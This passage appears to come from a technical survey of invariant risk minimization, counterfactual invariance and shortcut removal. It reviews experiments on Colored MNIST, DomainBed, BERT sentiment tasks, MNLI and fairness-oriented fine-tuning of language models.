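Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that invariant risk minimization can fail for reasons other than having too few environments. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, the class of the digit and the colour, and lowered the label noise to 10%. Colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% at test. The digit therefore predicts the label better than colour does even in training, so the problem should be easier than the original.

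The table shows each predictor's error, again as half the squared difference. The slope-constrained predictor is what IRMv1 approaches as λ grows.

| Predictor | 80% environment | 75% environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Slope constraint only | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

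The slope constraint produced a predictor that depends on colour more than one trained in the ordinary way. When digit and colour agree, it outputs 0.956 in their favour, and when they disagree, it outputs 0.294 in favour of the digit. The correct values are 0.946 and 0.385 in the 80% environment, and 0.929 and 0.500 in the 75% environment. In both environments, the output is therefore too high when digit and colour agree and too low when they disagree. Scaling every output by the same number cannot fix both errors. Because the errors balance exactly, the slope is zero and the penalty vanishes. Adding training environments changes nothing as long as colour matches the label in more than 72% of cases in each of them.

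The failure was milder with real networks and images. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 easily beat ERM at test time on the original coloured digits, but the two did about equally well on the altered version.

Kamath and colleagues' remarks on tuning are more damaging to the original result. Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the best worst-case accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment, but chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues selected an IRMv1 network by its performance on the training environments, its test error was notably higher than that of always predicting zero. The 66.9% therefore shows that IRM can find a good predictor on this dataset, but a developer without access to the test environment would not have known which of the trained networks it was.

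Sampling noise can also make the slope constraint fail. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the constraint yields a predictor that uses the digit, and changed the proportions by at most half a percentage point, about as much as they would vary in a finite sample. The only predictor that then satisfied the constraint was the one that always answers zero. A moderate λ avoids this, but the result again depends on a setting that nobody has a principled way to choose.

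### Ordinary training, done carefully

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether the specialized methods were better than ERM in practice. Both researchers had worked on the IRM paper. They built DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets with several environments each, and compared ERM with eight alternatives, including IRM. They held out each environment in turn for testing and tried 20 random settings for every method. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

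They also compared three ways of choosing the settings. The accuracies below are averages over the test environments, so those for coloured digits cannot be compared with the 66.9% above.

| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits, ERM | Coloured digits, IRM | All seven datasets, ERM | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
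| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than about one point under any of the three rules. IRM's large advantage on coloured digits appeared only when the settings came from the test environment. Even then, it led slightly across all seven datasets only because of the digits, and on the other six it averaged 69.0%, against 70.7% for ERM.

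A defender of IRM can reply that the other six datasets hardly test it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that, outside coloured digits, moving to a new environment changes how the images look but probably not how the label relates to the image, since a cartoon of a dog is still labelled as a dog. IRM was designed for associations that weaken or reverse between environments, and the benchmark contains few of those. The averages are therefore limited evidence about IRM's principle, but they are still discouraging for anyone who hoped to apply it routinely to photographs.

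ERM's strength came partly from a larger network and partly from data augmentation, which means randomly changing the training images. For the photographic datasets, these changes included shifting the colours and turning one image in ten grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as removing features, since a network trained this way learns to ignore whatever the changes alter. But somebody has to decide that colour should not matter, so the strongest baseline for learning invariance from data included a little invariance that people had specified by hand. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz switched augmentation off for the two digit datasets, because the builders of those datasets knew which feature was the shortcut and using that knowledge would have been cheating.

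Later work has mostly strengthened ordinary training. *ERM++* (2023) tuned it further and beat both the earlier ERM results and every recent specialized method on DomainBed. It also matched methods that use large text encoders or update the model with test data. IRM's success on digits depends on how the colours vary. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) gave each label two colours and tested two kinds of environments. One kind used a single colour per label in each environment, and the other mixed each label's two colours 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM in any of the tests, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. When labels share no colours, changing the mix within a label leaves colour just as reliable a guide to the label.

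In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) describes the evidence for IRM over ERM as limited, citing all three critiques above. The paper's explanation is that a single label per image carries too little information to identify an invariant mechanism, and that the exact objective is too hard to optimize. Lopez-Paz still defends the principle and wants to apply it to language models instead.

### Declared and learned invariance

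Unlike a graph, IRM does not show its users which shifts a predictor should withstand. Subbaswamy and colleagues cite earlier medical research in which a model trained on hospital patients with pneumonia learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The hospital had a policy of sending asthmatic patients directly to intensive care, where they did well. If the model had been used to decide whom to admit, some of the patients in most danger would have been sent home. Data from a second hospital would help IRM only if that hospital treated asthmatic patients differently. If both hospitals followed the same policy, asthma would predict survival equally well in both, and the constraint would keep it as a predictor. In the same way, if colour had matched the label in 90% of images in both training environments of Colored MNIST, the constraint would have given IRM no basis for rejecting colour.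 A doctor who drew the graph could mark the admission policy as something that may change without ever having seen it change, but could use that knowledge only if the data recorded which patients went to intensive care.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also sort stable predictors into three levels, by how precisely they remove an unstable arrow. At the lowest level, a method can only choose what to condition on. At the second, graph surgery removes all the arrows into a variable. At the highest, counterfactual methods remove a single arrow, for example by subtracting the estimated effect of one variable on another, but they need further assumptions about the form of the relationships. The data-driven methods that Subbaswamy and colleagues review all work by conditioning. IRM also targets an ordinary conditional distribution, that of the label given the learned features.

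The cost of this restriction is visible in the aspirin example, where two hospitals prescribe aspirin to different patients. There are four combinations of aspirin and chest pain, and the risk of lung cancer differs between the hospitals in every one of them. It also differs under every way of grouping the combinations, unless all four go into one group. The full IRM constraint would therefore give every patient a risk of 12%, with an average squared error of 0.106 at both hospitals. The surgery predictor has errors of 0.091 and 0.086. IRM cannot return it, because it is not optimal at either hospital. It is a compromise that happens to be the same at both. (Ordinary training on the pooled records would give the same predictions as surgery here, but only because the two invented prescribing policies mirror each other.)

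In exchange, IRM doesn't require anyone to name the nuisance factor. The chest X-rays came without a record of their style, but the hospital's name is nearly always on file. Comparing hospitals might therefore help with a nuisance factor that no one has noticed or that no one could describe, while a graph over named variables can't.

Choosing suitable environments also takes knowledge, however. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing about invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious associations and destroy the invariance one hopes to find. Lopez-Paz calls the lack of a recipe for choosing environments a central obstacle, although some algorithms, such as XRM (2024), now try to discover environments from the data.

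### The graph behind each kind of invariance

Choosing a method also commits the user to assumptions about causes, because methods that learn from several environments differ in what they require to stay the same across them. Some match how often a feature occurs overall, others match how often it occurs among examples with the same label, and IRM matches how often each label occurs among examples with the same feature.

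Suppose two hospitals have the pneumonia rates of Mount Sinai and the NIH, 34.2% and 1.2%, and that at both, a certain lung opacity appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. This is the kind of feature a model should rely on, since it reflects the disease and not the scanner.

| What has to match between hospitals | Hospital with 34.2% pneumonia | Hospital with 1.2% pneumonia | Does the opacity pass? |
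|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all films with the opacity | 34% | 11% | No |
| Share with the opacity among patients with pneumonia, and among those without | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% | Yes |
| Risk of pneumonia given the opacity (IRM) | 81% | 9% | No |

IRM would reject the opacity because the probability of disease given the opacity depends on how common the disease is. The right requirement here is that features have the same distribution across environments within each label, since the disease causes the opacity and only the rate of disease differs between environments.

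IRM's requirement is right for other problems, such as Colored MNIST, where the digit's shape determines the provisional label. Both approaches could work on the existing dataset, but Arjovsky and colleagues point out that matching features within each label would fail if the mix of digits differed between environments. Suppose one environment had far more sevens than the other. Images labelled 1 would then have a different mix of shapes in each environment, so matching would penalize the network for using shape. IRM would not, because a seven would still have the same chance of being labelled 1 in both.

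Choosing between these methods requires knowing whether the label is a cause or an effect of the features and what differs between the environments. A causal graph records both facts. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *A Unified Causal View of Domain Invariant Representation Learning*, argue more generally that whether a notion of invariance suits a real problem depends on the causal structure behind the data. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, add that the usual advice to predict a label from its causes is useless when the label causes the input, because the input then contains no causes of the label. They derive a separate method for that case.

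Learning from environments is closer to drawing a graph than it looks, because IRM's users also assume a rough graph. They never draw it, and they have no easy way to notice when it is wrong. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly conclude from their experiments that each algorithm assumes a different kind of invariance, and that none of these assumptions can be tested in advance. IRM needs a much smaller graph than surgery does, though. It concerns the direction of a few arrows between the label, the environment and unnamed parts of the input, which a person may well know even for images and text.

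### Subjects, mistakes and prompts as environments

Researchers have recently carried the idea over to language models, where it is less obvious what an environment should be.

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, used subject areas as the environments. They aimed to train a small model on a larger model's worked solutions without teaching it habits that apply to only one subject. They had GPT-4.5 reduce each of 50,000 reasoning problems to a graph of its logical steps, then write four versions with the same logic, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science.

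During training, the method computes the gradient, the direction in which each weight should move, separately for each subject. For each weight, it takes the variance V of the four gradients and multiplies the average update by exp(−τV), with τ set to 0.5. If the four versions of a problem give similar gradients for a weight, the update is almost unchanged. If the gradients differ widely, the update shrinks towards zero. IRMv1 uses the gradient for a single scaling number, whereas this method compares gradients for all the weights being adapted.

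On the ARB reasoning benchmark, the student model reached 79.4% accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problem, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 73.2% for the best of the other methods. Cheng and colleagues also found that the spread of the model's internal representations across versions of the same problem fell from 0.142 to 0.031. The training directly encourages something close to this, so the accuracy is better evidence. Each pass through the data took twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

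These gains are much larger than those IRM achieved on photographs. However, the student was LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, and the result may not hold for current models that already reason well across subjects. The method also falls short of learning invariance without a graph, because the researchers decided beforehand that the subject should not affect the reasoning and created examples in which the subject changes and the logic stays fixed. In the terms used for X-rays, the subject is a nuisance factor that they named and intervened on.

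Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, use IRM to explain why models trained on incorrect solutions did better on unfamiliar kinds of test than those trained on correct ones. Developers who fine-tune a model on worked solutions usually discard those with a wrong final answer. Starting from five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, Tian and colleagues trained some versions only on correct solutions and others only on incorrect ones. After training on mathematics, the models trained on incorrect solutions scored on average 12 points higher on general reasoning tests and 4 points higher on other reasoning tests. After training on general knowledge questions, their advantage outside that area was 1 to 2 points.

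For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on mathematics, the scores were:

| Training solutions | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 53.5% | 51.4% |
| Incorrect only | 53.5% | 66.2% |
| Both | 52.7% | 65.6% |

Tian and colleagues sort the incorrect solutions into nine types of error and propose treating each type as an environment. They argue that a model that learns from many kinds of failed reasoning has to rely on what stays valid across all of them.

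The measurements are striking, but they are weak evidence for this explanation. The comparison used ordinary fine-tuning, with no penalty for features that differ between error types. The proposed environments also differed greatly in size. In the mathematics data, 2,599 of the 3,660 classified errors belonged to one type and only 8 to the rarest. Mixing correct and incorrect solutions worked about as well as using incorrect ones alone, which would also happen if the models simply benefited from more varied text. Tian and colleagues report that the loss fell more slowly on incorrect solutions and interpret this as less overfitting, an explanation that doesn't require environments.

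Lopez-Paz proposes using the prompt as the environment when the model answers a question, instead of during training. The model first lists perspectives that might change the answer, then answers once from each perspective and extracts what the answers have in common. For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers share nothing, the model should decline to answer. An existing technique, self-consistency, samples many answers to one fixed prompt and takes a majority vote, so it cannot reveal a mistake that the prompt causes.

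Lopez-Paz expects this to work better than IRM did on images because a language model's answer includes its reasoning. A classifier's output of "waterbird" doesn't show whether it used the bird or the lake behind it, while a written explanation might mention the lake. The advantage depends on the explanation accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer, as Lopez-Paz acknowledges. The proposal is a sketch without experiments, so it has no scores to compare with those of the other two papers.

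It also has IRM's oldest limitation, which is that a shortcut passes the test if it has the same strength in every environment. All the perspectives come from one model trained on one body of text, so if that text repeats a false claim often enough, the rheumatologist and the haematologist will agree on it. Lopez-Paz suggests using different models, retrieved documents or real-world experiments to supply environments that do not share the error.

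## Product reviews and sentence pairs: a coarse graph for text

Methods that compare environments cannot detect a shortcut that is equally strong in all of them. But people often already suspect a particular shortcut. Someone training a model to recognise helpful product reviews may worry that it will simply favour cheerful ones, and most shopping sites store each review with a star score that roughly indicates its mood. Veitch and colleagues show how to use such a record with data from a single environment. Their method needs only a very coarse causal graph, in which nobody has to name what the text contains.

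### Three unnamed parts

Let Y be whether readers marked a review as helpful and Z the sentiment of the review. Veitch and colleagues observe that a property of the text matters only through its causal relation to Y and Z, so they divide everything one could compute from the text into three parts:

- The **Z-free part** is whatever Z does not affect. If sentiment has no influence on which topics a reviewer covers, topic belongs here.
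- The **Y-free part** has no direct causal link to Y. Exclamation marks that readers ignore would be an example.
- The **entangled part** has causal links to both. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful.

Nobody has to say which words belong to which part, and a part need not consist of words at all.

Helpfulness is a causal task, since readers vote after reading the text. Predicting a film's star rating from a review is anti-causal, because the reviewer writes the text to explain the rating. In that second task, Z could be the film's genre. The two graphs differ only in the arrows between the text and Y:

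| Part of the text | Helpfulness of a review (causal) | Star rating of a film (anti-causal) |
|---|---|---|
| Z-free | Z-free part → Y | Y → Z-free part |
| Entangled | Z → entangled part → Y | Z → entangled part ← Y |
| Y-free | Z → Y-free part | Z → Y-free part |

In both graphs, there is also a dashed line between Y and Z, which stands for a non-causal association. This association can come from confounding, for example if books get more cheerful reviews than clothes and people who buy books are also more likely to click "helpful". It can also come from selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, then horror will be associated with high ratings in the data.

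An ordinary model exploits the dashed line. It learns from the Y-free part what Z is, and from Z what Y probably is.

### Counterfactual invariance and what it looks like in data

Write X(z) for the text that would have existed if Z had been z and nothing else had been different. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except in cases that have zero probability. This is a requirement on every single text, not on averages. It amounts to saying that f depends only on the Z-free part. When Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, the same condition is known as counterfactual fairness.

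Reviewers write one version of a review, so ordinary data never contain both sides of the equation. But Veitch and colleagues prove that every invariant predictor leaves a pattern in ordinary data, which they call its signature:

| Graph | Signature of an invariant predictor |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal | f(X) is independent of Z among examples with the same Y |
| Causal, with confounding but no selection | f(X) is independent of Z across all examples |
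| Causal, with selection but no confounding, if the association is purely spurious | f(X) is independent of Z among examples with the same Y |

Each row follows from d-separation, the rules for reading associations off a graph. Since f depends only on the Z-free part, we need to find which paths connect that part to Z.

In the star-rating graph, the path Z-free part ← rating - - genre is open until we condition on the rating. The other path is already blocked because it runs through the entangled part, which is a collider. So an invariant predictor's output must be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating. Across all reviews, the output will usually depend on genre. For example, if romances really do get higher ratings on this site, a good predictor will give them higher ratings.

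In the helpfulness graph, the arrow from the Z-free part points the other way, into helpfulness, which makes helpfulness a collider: Z-free part → helpfulness ← product type → sentiment. This path is blocked unless we condition on helpfulness, so the output must be independent of sentiment across all reviews. Conditioning would open the path. For example, a helpful review with little detail probably got its votes for another reason, such as being about a book, and book reviews tend to be positive.

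Under selection, helpfulness is a link in the chain Z-free part → helpfulness → filter ← sentiment. Training on filtered data opens this path, and conditioning on helpfulness closes it again. But conditioning on helpfulness also opens the path from the Z-free part through helpfulness and the entangled part to sentiment. The theorem therefore also requires the association to be *purely spurious*, meaning that, given Z and the Z-free part, the rest of the text gives no further information about Y. If confounding and selection both operate in a causal task, neither signature is guaranteed.

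*Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same three graphs to work out what to condition on when correcting a trained language model.

### One independence without the other

Some invented counts show how much the two signatures differ. Suppose a film site has 100 reviews of romances and 100 of horror films. A predictor uses only general praise, which does not depend on genre. It predicts a high rating for 80% of the reviews that gave a high rating and 20% of those that did not.

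| Reviews | Gave a high rating | Of these, predicted high | Gave a low rating | Of these, predicted high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 80 | 64 | 20 | 4 |
| Horror | 20 | 16 | 80 | 16 |

Genre makes no difference to the prediction among reviews with the same rating, but across all reviews, 68 romances are predicted high compared with 32 horror films.

In another example, there are 100 cheerful and 100 gloomy product reviews, and half of each group are detailed. The predictor labels a review helpful if it is detailed. Detail raises a review's chance of being helpful by 40 percentage points. Cheerful reviews are also 40 points more likely to be helpful than gloomy ones, because more of them are about books.

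| Reviews | Helpful | Of these, predicted helpful | Not helpful | Of these, predicted helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 70 | 45 | 30 | 5 |
| Gloomy | 30 | 25 | 70 | 25 |

This time the predictor picks exactly 50 reviews from each group, so its output is independent of sentiment overall. But the output depends on sentiment among the helpful reviews, where the predictor picks 64% of the cheerful ones and 83% of the gloomy ones.

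Both predictors are perfectly invariant, and each would fail the other's test.

### Turning the signature into a penalty

To train a network towards a signature, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty based on *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It uses a similarity function k, which is close to 1 for two similar outputs and close to 0 for very different ones. If a and a′ are outputs drawn from one group, and b and b′ from the other, then

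MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b).

The terms cancel when outputs are as similar across the two groups as within them. With the usual choices of k, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

For a yes/no label and a nuisance factor with two values, the penalties are:

- **marginal**: the MMD between outputs for Z = 0 and outputs for Z = 1;
- **conditional**: the same distance computed separately among examples with Y = 0 and with Y = 1, then added up.

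Training minimizes the ordinary error plus λ times one of the two penalties. In the film example, if k is 1 for equal predictions and 0 otherwise, MMD² is 0.26 across all reviews and 0 within each rating. In the helpfulness example, MMD² is 0 across all reviews, and the two conditional terms add up to 0.15. A penalty that does not match the graph would therefore push the network away from a predictor that is already invariant.

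When Z can take many values, as text length can, one can group the values into bins and compare every pair of bins. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) does this for models that score a language model's answers.

### Planted tokens, star scores and negation

In 2021, Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Their most controlled experiment used the first twenty tokens of Amazon clothing reviews, with Y indicating four or five stars. They drew Z by coin flip and marked it in the text by adding suffixes to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" when Z was 1 and got a different suffix when Z was 0. Then they resampled the reviews so that Y and Z agreed in only 30% of them. Because they had added the suffixes themselves, they could swap them to get exact counterfactuals.

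The task is anti-causal, so the conditional penalty should work better, and it did. Swapping the suffixes changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels under the conditional penalty, with little loss of accuracy. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty made the model much less accurate.

A more natural test used the star score as Z, standing in for sentiment, and two labels as Y that sentiment should plausibly not affect. The first label was whether readers found the review helpful, which is a causal task. The second was whether the product was tagged "Clothing", which is anti-causal because the kind of product shapes the text. In the training data for both, Y and Z again agreed 30% of the time.

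The researchers then swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. In each task, the penalty that matched the graph made predictions less sensitive to the swap. On the clothing tag, the marginal penalty made them *more* sensitive than no penalty at all. The film example may explain why. A network trained to predict high ratings equally often for both genres can do so by detecting horror films and raising their scores, which makes it depend more on genre.

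They also varied how often Y and Z agreed at test time. Ordinary models lost accuracy quickly as the association reversed, and on helpfulness they did worse than chance once agreement reached 80%. Models with the matching penalty were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data but held up better on other data. The texts are real, but the researchers created the shifts artificially. To create the association with helpfulness, for instance, they set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews.

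The last dataset needed no such manipulation. MNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and a model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the second sentences often produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "not", so negation predicts that label. The task is anti-causal because the writers were told which label to aim for. The conditional penalty greatly improved *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and negation that the model handles worst, and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did not help. When λ was too high, the model gave every pair the same answer, so its worst-group accuracy was zero.

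Across these datasets, a person specifying the graph only needed to know the direction of one arrow to choose the better penalty, but getting that direction wrong hurt performance.

### Matching distributions is not invariance

The signature is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Suppose half of the gloomy reviews and half of the cheerful ones are long, and a predictor picks the long gloomy reviews and the short cheerful ones. It picks half the reviews in each group, so its output is independent of tone and the marginal penalty is zero. But changing any review's tone while keeping its length would reverse the prediction.

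Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that for a predictor with two possible outputs, no set of independences limits how often a change in Z would change the output. They also show that when all variables are discrete, an invariant predictor can almost never use anything that Z affects. If Z affects every variable, the only invariant predictors are nearly always those that give the same output for every input. This is a problem when Z is sentiment, which could influence almost any choice of words. They leave open how far the result extends beyond discrete models.

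The BERT experiments are somewhat reassuring. Networks trained with the right penalty became less sensitive to changes in Z, so they evidently did not learn anything like the long-gloomy rule. But the tests covered only planted suffixes and adjectives from a fixed list, and a model could pass them while still reacting to sentiment expressed in other ways.

The method can also discard more than it should, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge, when its derivation's assumption that nothing outside the graph links Z to the Z-free part fails. If cheerful people also happen to write better prose, for example, prose quality will be associated with sentiment although neither causes the other, and the marginal penalty will discourage the model from using prose quality.

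### Who decides what counts as a nuisance?

The penalties require a value of Z for every training text, so someone must first name the nuisance factor and find a record of it. Identifying the factor from the data would be more convenient. In 2021, Gardner and colleagues proposed a simple criterion, arguing that any correlation between a single word and the label in a language task is spurious.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022), by one of the researchers behind the penalties, tests this idea on a toy language. Every sentence names a food, then has a verb that may be negated, then an adjective. If 40% of the sentences praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi, the word "pizza" indicates praise 80% of the time. The word is therefore informative, but the label is invariant to it, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would not change the sentiment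 of any sentence. Relying on the word is the classic shortcut, and it will mislead a model wherever people prefer sushi.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose four descriptions are equally common:

| Description | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| is delicious | positive |
| isn't disappointing | positive |
| is disappointing | negative |
| isn't delicious | negative |

If half the sentences with "isn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "delicious", neither word alone predicts the sentiment, even though changing either one reverses it. Real text is hardly ever so balanced, so nearly every word correlates with the label to some extent, and we cannot tell from the correlations which words are shortcuts. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain. A person has to judge that the food does not determine the sentiment, which is the same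 kind of judgement as leaving an arrow out of a graph.

The toy language also raises a problem for the MNLI experiment. Neither correlation nor invariance distinguishes "isn't" from "delicious", so treating negation as a nuisance requires another reason. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate irrelevant features, such as a director's name in a film review, from necessary ones, such as "not", which even a perfect reader has to use. They erased features from the internal representation of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT. Erasing a planted "!!" did little harm, but erasing the word overlap between the two sentences, a necessary feature, greatly reduced accuracy on the examples most affected. They object that the main results on counterfactual invariance assume purely spurious associations, which they consider the less common kind in language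 tasks.

The anti-causal graph offers a partial answer because it determines which counterfactual is meant. A writer asked to contradict the sentence "The shop opened in May" might write "The shop did not open in May" or "The shop opened in June". Here Z is the writer's decision to use negation, and changing it while keeping the label fixed turns one of these into the other. A good model should classify both as contradictions. This doesn't require the model to ignore the word "not", and deleting the word would be the wrong test because that also changes the label. The MNLI experiment measured accuracy by group and did not compare such pairs, so it shows that the conditional penalty reduced over-reliance on negation, but not that the model became invariant.

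Current models still have this problem. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found large differences in accuracy between questions with the same content, depending on whether they expressed negation with a prefix or the word "not".

Software can help find nuisance factors. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for features that a trained classifier associates too strongly with a label, then rewrites texts without the feature and measures how far the predicted probability of that label falls. A drop shows that the classifier uses the feature, but a person still has to decide whether it should.

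Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, name the legitimate features instead of Z. In their Kindle reviews, "free" was correlated with negative sentiment because people complained about free books. They replaced words like "boring" with antonyms, reversed the label, and trained a simple classifier on both versions. A review that contained both "free" and one of these words then had a counterpart that kept "free" but had the opposite label, which weakened the link between "free" and negative sentiment. The same procedure can weaken a shortcut that nobody has noticed. On reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the sentiment, accuracy rose by 12 to 25 percentage points. Opposites are easy to list for sentiment, but much harder for helpfulness.

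### The cost of ignoring entangled features

Suppose reviewers call a film "hilarious" only if it is a comedy and they liked it. The word then guarantees a high rating, but it also depends on genre, because the same reviewer would not have used it about an equally good horror film. A counterfactually invariant predictor therefore has to ignore it. If the text contained no other information, such a predictor could only give every review the average rating. A model that predicted a high rating when the word appeared, and the average otherwise, would do better at any site where the word occurs.

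Veitch and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that invariance does not always give the best protection. They consider new settings that differ only in confounding or selection, with the same graph and overall label frequencies. In anti-causal tasks, the invariant predictor with the lowest training error also has the lowest error of all invariant predictors in the new setting. The same result for causal tasks assumes that the association is purely spurious and that any confounder adds to the effect of the Z-free part without altering it. For the invariant predictor to have the lowest worst-case error among *all* predictors, the association must be purely spurious in anti-causal tasks too, a condition that "hilarious" violates.

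A person who knows that a feature has some legitimate influence on the label can limit its effect on the prediction without removing it. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) proposes a penalty that pulls this effect towards the feature's estimated causal effect on the label, instead of towards zero. This requires estimating the strength of an arrow in the graph, which is harder to get right than deciding whether the arrow exists.

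### Environments in place of a recorded Z

If Z was not recorded but the data come from several sources, one can apply similar constraints to the source. For anti-causal tasks, such as the lung opacity example with two hospitals, this means matching features across sources within each label. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, show that when the text causes the label and a confounder affects both the label and Z, the features should instead be independent of the source overall. As with the penalties on Z, the wrong constraint can increase a model's dependence on the nuisance factor.

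Invariant risk minimization (IRM) has had mixed results on text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier work on MNLI, IRM helped little when text genres served as environments but did better when researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

Their own experiments are of the second kind. The researchers planted shortcuts in three datasets, one of them helpfulness votes on Amazon book reviews, in three ways: by letting the label generate the shortcut, by confounding and by selection. The shortcut was strong in both training environments, but stronger in one than the other, and it reversed at test. IRM beat ordinary training on the reversed data in all nine combinations of dataset and method, by 7 to 58 percentage points, but scored 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training data. It also did well on a shortcut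 they had not planted, the association between gender and profession in online biographies. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy after the association reversed was 79% with IRM and 43% without.

Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that the origin of a shortcut matters less than whether the environments expose it. This is limited evidence against needing a graph because, as they acknowledge, they kept the frequency of each label the same in every environment. Differences in that frequency make IRM reject good features in anti-causal tasks, which is one of the main ways the graph matters. They also needed gender records to build environments in which the association between gender and profession differed. Anyone with those records could have used the conditional penalty, which they did not test.

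IRM was less successful with shortcuts that carry meaning. When the researchers inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 19 points. A strong IRM penalty reduced this loss to 5 points, but overall test accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. A weaker penalty preserved overall accuracy but left most of the sensitivity to the names. All of these results come from DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, with only its final layer trained.

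### Invariance when the output is an essay

Exact equality between f(X(z)) and f(X(z′)) is too strict for a chatbot, because its answers to a man and a woman may differ in a pronoun and still contain the same advice. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore require only that the substance and tone stay the same. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender mentioned, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Because they had both versions of each prompt, they could compare the model's answers directly and did not need an independence signature.

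The experiments started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which was first trained on conversations that mention no people. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that another model scores highly, made it more helpful. It also widened the differences between groups, partly because the scoring model rated the same answer differently depending on who the prompt said was asking.

The most effective remedy was to take the answers to both prompts, swap gendered or racial words where necessary, score all the answers under the same prompt, and penalize any difference in the average score. Three other language models, acting as judges, gave the resulting model the best ratings for consistency. Forcing the model to give each next word the same probability under both prompts worked well on multiple-choice tests but much less well on open-ended answers, which started out alike and then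 diverged.

All the remedies slowed the growth of the differences but did not prevent it. The model before reinforcement learning was the most invariant but the least helpful, much like a classifier that gives every review the average rating. Equal average scores are also a weaker condition than equal distributions, and answers with quite different advice can earn the same score. So even with exact counterfactual pairs, Demir and colleagues could train only towards a proxy for the invariance they wanted.

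## Birds on water and chest X-rays: using labels for the shortcut

Image collections sometimes record the nuisance factor, such as the habitat in a wildlife photograph or the patient's sex in a hospital file. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) use such records to train classifiers that ignore the factor. They tested the method on two tasks: telling waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appear over water, and detecting pneumonia when most of the women in the training data have it and most of the men do not. The method needs the record for every training image but not for new images.

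### A population without the association

In their graph, the label Y and the nuisance factor Z both shape the image X, and a non-causal association links Y and Z. The label reaches the image only through an unobserved part, X*, which in a photograph is roughly the bird itself:

Y → X* → X ← Z

The joint distribution is then

P(Y) · P(Z | Y) · P(X* | Y) · P(X | X*, Z).

Only the second factor may change. Waterbirds may appear over water in 90% of the photographs from one site and 10% of those from another, but the share of waterbirds, the look of each kind of bird, and the way bird and background combine into a picture all stay the same. (Real waterbirds do seek out water, so an arrow from Y to Z might be more accurate. The four factors would be the same.)

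Makar and colleagues also assume that every combination of bird and background occurs in training, and that some function could recover X* from the image. Nobody has to know that function or say which pixels belong to X*.

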